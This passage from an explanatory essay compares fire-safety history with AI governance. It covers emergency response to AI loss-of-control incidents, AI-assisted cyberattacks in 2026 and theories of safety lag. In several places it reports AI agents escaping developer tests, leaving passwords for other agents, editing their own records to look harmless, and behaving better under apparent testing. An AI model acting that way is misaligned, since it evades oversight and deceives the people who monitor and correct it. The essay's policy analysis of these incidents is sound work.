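The exercise is useful for finding missing plans, but it did not test any existing ones. Participants had no preparation and no real systems to shut down, and the researchers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Many participants thought an effective response to the second round might be nearly impossible, but the agents had already spread worldwide in the scenario, so their view is weak evidence about the chances of stopping the agents on the first day. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants might have better tools for attribution, which could show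 whether those tools change participants' decisions.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also recommends better protection of model weights and a stronger safety culture. Both are worthwhile, but they are preventive measures.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Real responders faced a harder test that autumn, when attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply. The attackers remained in control of their agents, but many of the agencies that handled these attacks would also respond if someone lost control of an agent.

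Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate in October was roughly eight times the spring rate.

The figures do not show how much of the rise was due to AI. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but its use often leaves no clear trace in the victim's records. One flaw in a widely used product can also produce hundreds of reports, and organizations may report more readily when breaches are in the news.

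Whatever the cause, someone had to read the reports. New York's fire headquarters also reached the limit of what it could receive in 1912, when its telegraph could not take signals from more factory alarms. A privacy regulator can fall behind without letting an attack spread, because its main job is to protect people's data, not to repair networks. A backlog at a cyber agency would be more dangerous because it could delay a warning about a new kind of attack.

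Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has to concentrate on the worst cases. Its 2025 review counted 429 incidents, of which 204 were nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That is about four nationally significant incidents a week. If they rose as fast as Japan's reports did, the agency would face more than 30 a week. Nothing indicates that the most serious incidents rose that much, but an agency that can manage four a week could not handle eight times as many just by working harder.

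On November 24 the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports the agency's assessment that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen.

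The British government had already given businesses this advice in April, when it recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The agency's assessment therefore suggests that the main problem was adoption, as it was with sprinklers. But the agency could judge only the attacks it had seen, and a new method might be harder to notice.

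Defenses that stop "nearly all" attacks still let more through when attacks multiply. If good practice stops 95 percent of attempts, and attackers go from 100 attempts a month to 800, the number that succeed rises from 5 to 40. A company with excellent defenses would still need people who could contain a break-in, and would need them more often.

### The PHP emergency

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). AI had given the defenders a head start, but they lost part of it when word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready.

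The fixes also helped attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. AI can speed up turning that change into an attack. After a release like this, every site needs to install the update before someone develops a working attack.

If half of the remaining vulnerable sites update each day, only about 3 percent are still exposed after five days, compared with 50 percent if the first half takes five days to update. How quickly sites install a fix can therefore matter more than how quickly developers write it. Servers that don't update automatically stay exposed until someone installs the fix.

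TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others did not wait before temporarily limiting access to their sites. The limits reduced their traffic but gave them time, much as a network shutdown would, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, which shows that the danger was real. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation by then. Quick repairs probably helped to limit the danger, but attackers may also have found the flaws hard to use at scale, or have broken into sites whose owners had not yet noticed.

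The emergency mostly tested prevention, because the defenders were trying to fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. An update does not remove an intruder who is already inside or cancel the passwords they have stolen. If thousands of sites had needed help removing intruders in the same week, they would have run short of trained people rather than software fixes.

### Failures within reach and failures nobody has tested

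Today's responders can probably contain an agent that runs on its operator's own machines, provided someone recognizes the alert. The UK AI Security Institute did this within an hour in July. Responders can also limit attacks that use familiar methods against well-maintained systems, and can repair a flaw in common software if they learn of it before attackers do. In each case, somebody with authority over the affected machines already knows what to do.

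A surge of ordinary attacks is a less certain case. Japan's regulator kept receiving reports in October, but the number of reports does not measure how quickly victims got help. Extra staff and automatic sorting of reports could increase capacity, though someone would have to check that the sorting did not overlook important reports.

The largest untested failure is an agent that copies itself to computers belonging to several companies in different countries. Responders would have to find every copy, persuade each company to act, and keep the agent from returning, perhaps while it tried to mislead them. None of the break-ins disclosed in 2026 required such a response, and it would be impossible if the agent ran on a downloadable model.

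There is no public record of a government using Gruetzemacher's Class 1 measures against an AI system, so estimates of how well a network shutdown would work, or what it would cost, are based on reasoning, not experience. A full trial would do too much harm, but officials could practice on a small network built for the purpose, with real cloud companies and a harmless agent that moves between them.

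An even cheaper drill, which needs no AI, would be to send an urgent warning to a cyber agency's public email address on a Friday night and time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to act. Australia had an unplanned test of this kind in September 2026, when a warning email went unopened for almost 36 hours.

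## Theories of why safety trails, and objections to the comparison

Textile mills had used sprinklers for years by 1911, but New York's factories still lacked them, so slow invention cannot explain every lag in safety. Scholars have proposed other explanations, and each implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | Main claim | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The pacing problem | Law changes more slowly than technology | The widest gaps where technology changes fastest |
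| Collingridge's dilemma | Risks are hard to foresee early and hard to control late | Early rules that miss the danger, late ones that cost far more |
| Turner's failures of foresight | Organizations explain warnings away | A record of dismissed warnings before each disaster |
| Birkland's focusing events | Disasters briefly open the way to reform | Laws soon after disasters and few in between |
| Losses that fall on others | Builders gain while other people bear the loss | More care where the builder or its insurer pays |

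### Law that moves more slowly than technology

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers as therefore having to choose between "reckless action", taken without enough facts, and "paralysis".

New York's office fires of 1970 only partly fit this account. The code had not caught up with the new towers, but the city council passed Local Law 5 fairly quickly. Most of the delay came afterward, before owners had to comply, and the speed of building technology cannot explain it.

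In AI, the clearest example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, cites a projection that the cost of training such a model would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would drop below $100 million in about 16 months, and developers could then train models above the operations threshold that the law would not cover.

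However, legislators had anticipated part of this problem. An early version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the operations threshold, but they removed that clause under political pressure. The gap therefore resulted partly from bargaining rather than slowness.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about robots, makes the pacing problem easier to test by dividing the delay into three parts: the time before officials learn of a problem, the time they take to respond, and the time before policy adjusts who gains and who loses. For example, a faster legislature would have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach only if it had already made reporting mandatory.

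*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also lags behind capability. This can hold back law as well, because lawmakers cannot require a proven safeguard if none exists.

Existing laws can apply to AI even where no AI-specific law exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the prosecution of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disrupted the early internet in 1988, to show that oversight often falls to the courts when specific rules are lacking. Courts can punish the person responsible, but usually only after the damage has occurred.

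### Risks that are hard to see early and hard to control late

David Collingridge set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. He wrote that by the time the need for change is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). According to *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009), this happens because companies invest in a technology, builders put up infrastructure for it, and users form habits around it.

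Grenfell Tower supports the second half of the dilemma, because a second staircase would have been far easier to add during design than after the tower was built. The first half fits tall buildings poorly, because the Cairo's neighbors and New York's fire chief both saw the danger early.

In AI, the dilemma is sharpest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. Some of the danger was foreseeable here too. OpenAI and Anthropic were running hacking tests because they expected their models might be able to break into computers, but they did not foresee the particular routes their agents took.

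To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge favored arrangements that people can change as evidence comes in. On this view, a developer that is unsure of a model's dangers should first offer the model on machines the developer controls, because that decision is reversible. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a further reason to act before the evidence is complete. If harm spreads quickly from one system to the next, a later, better-informed intervention may no longer work.

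### Warnings that organizations explain away

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, argued in the 1970s that large disasters follow "failures of foresight", in which people overlook warnings because of what they already believe about the hazard. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this tradition to AI companies. They rely most on Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in its booster rockets failed. Engineers had recorded seal damage on earlier flights, but each safe return made it seem more acceptable, and eventually those who wanted to delay the launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

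Wang Fuk Court, where officials let work continue despite residents' complaints, fits Turner's account well. So does OpenAI's decision on June 27, 2026, to let its agents keep running after an alert. As with *Challenger*, the people who wanted to continue did not have to show that continuing was safe.

The theory is hard to test because investigators read the warnings after they know the outcome. Suppose a monitoring tool raises 1,000 alerts and only one concerns a real break-in. Someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99.9 percent of the time and still miss the break-in. To judge whether the June decision was careless, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

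Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full record exists only after a disaster, and that the evidence from AI companies also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest comparing successive versions of a company's safety framework. Changes should follow new safety findings if the company is learning, and rivals' moves if its standards are drifting. Nobody has yet done this systematically, and the weakened pledges to pause development would be a good place to start.

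Unlike NASA in the 1980s, several AI companies publicize the risks of their own products. This should make warnings easier to raise, but it doesn't guarantee that the person reading an alert at night has the authority or the inclination to stop a test.

### Disasters that open the way to reform

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event a "focusing event". It can push a neglected problem onto the agenda and strengthen people who already have a remedy. The law review note on steamboats gives the example of the *Henry Clay*, whose wreck near New York in July 1852 killed at least 70 people. Congress passed a safety law 33 days later. The law contained so much technical detail that someone had probably drafted much of it before the wreck.

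A law passed quickly can still be poor. Congress's earlier act, passed in 1838, the year the *Moselle*'s boilers exploded, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the word. It barred inspectors with a financial interest in building steamboats, but few people without such an interest knew enough about boilers. Illinois may face the same shortage when it needs independent AI auditors in 2028. Congress created a central inspection service only in 1871, six years after an explosion on the overloaded *Sultana* killed an estimated 1,700 people. By then the main problem was that operators broke the rules.

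The Triangle fire fits Birkland's account closely, since New York's legislators passed reforms soon afterward and were voting to undo some of them by 1915. But a disaster is not enough by itself to bring quick reform. The response to London's Lakanal House fire, which preceded the Grenfell fire, was slow.

*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) tested the idea on far more cases, using more than 15,000 gun bills and 14,585 state legislators over 12 years. It found that a mass shooting in a legislator's own district did not, on average, change how that legislator voted, because party loyalty was too strong. Birkland's theory should therefore work better for AI while opinion on it still crosses party lines, as it did when the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously.

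That vote is also evidence against a simple version of the theory. It came in May 2026, two months before the public learned of any break-in, and California's law was already in force by then. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the vote with the theory by treating product launches as focusing events. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 did not hurt people the way a fire does, but it made millions of people think about AI at once.

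### Builders who gain and others who pay

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give fire safety in the American garment industry as an example of a race to the bottom. Factory owners saved money on safety, while workers bore a risk they could not easily assess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a race ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their poor safety.

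This explains the Triangle factory's lack of sprinklers better than the pacing problem does, because a loft's owner would have had to pay for them even though they mainly benefited tenants and workers.

The AI evidence is more ambiguous. OpenAI's public products had safeguards that its test agents lacked, as we would expect if a company takes more care when its own customers could leave. But testers have a legitimate reason to switch safeguards off. Better evidence is that OpenAI faced no penalty under the main AI laws for telling Services Australia late.

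*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from a game-theory model that a limited AI disaster would not slow a winner-take-all race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose. A simplified version shows why. Let *W* be the winner's gain, *D* the loss that everyone suffers in a disaster, *p* the chance that a developer's own system is safe and *q* the chance that its rival's is. The developer's advantage from going first, compared with letting the rival do so, is

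*pW* + (*p* − *q*) × *D*

If the two developers are equally safe, *D* drops out, so even a terrible disaster gives neither a reason to hold back. If the developer believes its own system is safer, a larger *D* makes it more eager to go first. Under liability, whoever causes a disaster must also pay a penalty *P*, which reduces the advantage by (1 − *p*) × *P*. With two equally safe developers and *p* at 90 percent, *P* would have to be more than nine times the winner's gain to remove the advantage. No company could pay that, which is an argument for rules that apply before a disaster. The model leaves out some of what companies do, such as improving their safeguards after a rival's accident.

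### Insurers and private standards

Private bodies did much of the early work on fire safety. Insurance companies created Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products after shoddy wiring had made early electric lighting a fire hazard, according to The Roots of Progress. The Underwriters Laboratories label became valuable to manufacturers. The National Fire Protection Association grew out of a meeting that included the president of a Boston sprinkler company. According to Places Journal's *2021 Workshop*, the founders wanted to limit financial risk and make money, and fire codes have served both industry and public safety ever since. Independent checks on the association's modern sprinkler figures, such as Pew's death rates, are therefore valuable, though the association's origins don't make its figures wrong.

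AI insurers would have much less data than fire insurers, who can draw on thousands of fires a year. AI companies have disclosed only a few dozen cases of misbehaving agents, found in different ways. Many AI losses could also occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the companies use the same flawed model, it might see no claims for decades and then 10,000 at once.

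Fire insurers once had this problem too. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted many of them and gave the surviving insurers a reason to care about water mains and building materials across a whole city.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a private system for governing AI, with the aim of only "a modicum of order". The Ada Lovelace Institute is more skeptical of leaving governance to industry. Its report *Mission critical* (2023) looked at British regulation of medicines, food, transport, energy, finance and communications, and found that none of these sectors treats voluntary standards as sufficient. All have regulators with legal powers, and some of these regulators are large. The Civil Aviation Authority had about 1,270 staff and spent about £140 million a year, while the government had committed £100 million over 18 months to its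 new AI taskforce. Similarly, the Underwriters Laboratories label carried more weight once building codes also required safe wiring.

### Fire safety as a model for AI

The Roots of Progress used fire as a model for AI before 2026. Its essay credits the end of the great city fires to a combination of steam pumps, hydrants, professional crews, electric light and brick construction. The essay criticizes people in AI safety who reject any measure that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable, but it grants that they have good reason for caution because some disasters may be too severe to learn from.

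In a reply published by The Roots of Progress, a reader added that such measures have to develop together, because a hydrant is useful only if the nozzle suits its pressure. The valves and nozzles at One Meridian Plaza, for example, were mismatched. An AI operator would have a similar problem if its monitoring worked but it had no quick way to reach the victim.

Such comparisons are common among people who make policy. Participants interviewed for *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reasoned about AI governance by analogy with other technologies and institutions. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, including electricity, fire, an alien and a weapon. In Maas's view, no analogy is simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But analogies can influence people without their noticing. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who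 read about crime as a "beast" favored tougher policing more than those who read about it as a "virus".

The fire comparison draws attention to accidents, building codes and emergency crews, and away from people who use AI to do harm on purpose. Some fires are arson, but engineers don't design sprinklers mainly for arson.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons and concluded that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. One use is to warn against approaches that failed. The history of tall buildings can provide such warnings more easily than it can provide ready-made rules for AI.

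### What fire cannot do

Engineers know the physical laws of fire well. They can calculate how fast a chair burns, and after testing a door in a furnace, they can expect other doors of that design to behave much the same. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers could at least examine the seals on *Challenger* and measure their erosion. With an AI model, it is often unclear whether strange behavior is a warning sign or normal variation.

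A fire also has to spread through whatever is next to it, while software can be copied to another continent. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours, and the distance would hardly matter. Running the copy is harder, since holding that many weights in memory would take at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. For now this keeps the largest models off ordinary computers, but smaller models can already run on them.

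The most important difference is that an AI agent can look for ways around a safeguard, while a fire cannot. A safeguard that stops 93 percent of fires will probably do about as well next year. The same rate offers much less protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 7 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. An agent that learns from its failures would do better. In 2026, agents left notes and passwords that other agents used, and one edited its own record to look harmless.

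*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns of an "analogy trap" in AI policy, in which people treat AI as a mere instrument and miss the ways it acts unpredictably. Containment designed by analogy with fire could fall into this trap. The defense against repeated attempts is to treat each blocked attempt as an alarm. Each one gives the operator a chance to stop the agent, provided somebody is watching and has the power to act.

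### What software makes easier

Some differences favor AI. Within hours, a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, and the change reaches every customer. Nobody can retrofit a city's towers that quickly or all at once. If the main obstacle is getting safety measures adopted, as it was in much of the history of fire safety, this central control is a very large advantage.

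Under central control, one faulty update or stolen password can affect every customer at once. Central control also depends on the developer knowing what it is running, which OpenAI did not fully know during its July shutdown, and it does not help with downloaded weights.

AI safeguards are also cheaper to test than fire safeguards, because investigators can replay an agent's decision many times without needing 13 fire departments and an empty building. Unlike fire researchers, however, they have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test.

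### Whether slow adoption buys time

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. A hospital, for example, cannot use a new drug until somebody has tested it. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central.

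If they are right, governments have more time than a 3.6-month doubling of time horizons suggests. The earlier essay offers some evidence that adoption is slow. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown since.

The reply is that a system can be used dangerously before it is widely adopted. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use a system. Others can result from one capable user or one badly isolated test. Similarly, a city's fire risk depends partly on how many towers it has, but even the first tower taller than the fire ladders has tenants they cannot reach.

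The break-ins of 2026 support this reply. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development, but most of the agents involved were still inside developers' tests. The essay conceded that a control failure by an inconspicuous deployer might lead to catastrophe, for instance if an agent escaped and copied itself, but it classed catastrophic misalignment as speculative. Agents have since escaped from tests, though they have not shown that they can cause a catastrophe or survive a determined shutdown.

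oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is no evidence against the argument. A better objection is that slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. An organization that takes years to adopt AI may take just as long to adopt protection against other people's AI.

Kapoor and colleagues answer part of this well. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they do not rely on keeping the models from people who would misuse them, and resilience helps against a single attacker as much as against a general change. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than in theory. Both would repair vulnerable software and prepare backups now, but they disagree about whether to slow development as well.

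### Inferences that survive the differences

Conclusions from tall buildings that depend on how people and organizations behave apply best to AI, because people run both fire departments and AI companies. Owners put off protection when others bear the loss, officials assume that another department is responsible, and a signed form can conceal that a building is unsafe. Nothing about software makes these failures less likely. AI rules without inspection will therefore probably produce paperwork rather than safety, and a threshold chosen for convenience will probably leave out some of the systems it should cover.

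The argument for built-in protection also still holds, and it is stronger for AI because software is easy to copy and acts quickly. An automatic cut-off matters even more in a data center than a sprinkler does in a tower. A fire crew can arrive a few minutes late and still save most of a building, but an AI agent can send stolen files abroad before anyone reads the first alert.

Conclusions that depend on how fire behaves do not carry over to AI. The success rate of sprinklers does not predict how long an AI safeguard will hold against a model that looks for its weaknesses. The lags of 15 or 50 years in the building record do not predict lags in AI either, since a developer can update a hosted model overnight, while nobody can update every downloaded copy.

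The inference that AI safety can improve as fire safety did, one disaster at a time, is the least secure. Cities could learn from the Triangle fire because it stopped at one building and left witnesses, records and a state legislature that could act. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. The break-ins of 2026 were recoverable and clear enough, so developers and governments can still learn from failures like these as cities learned from fires.
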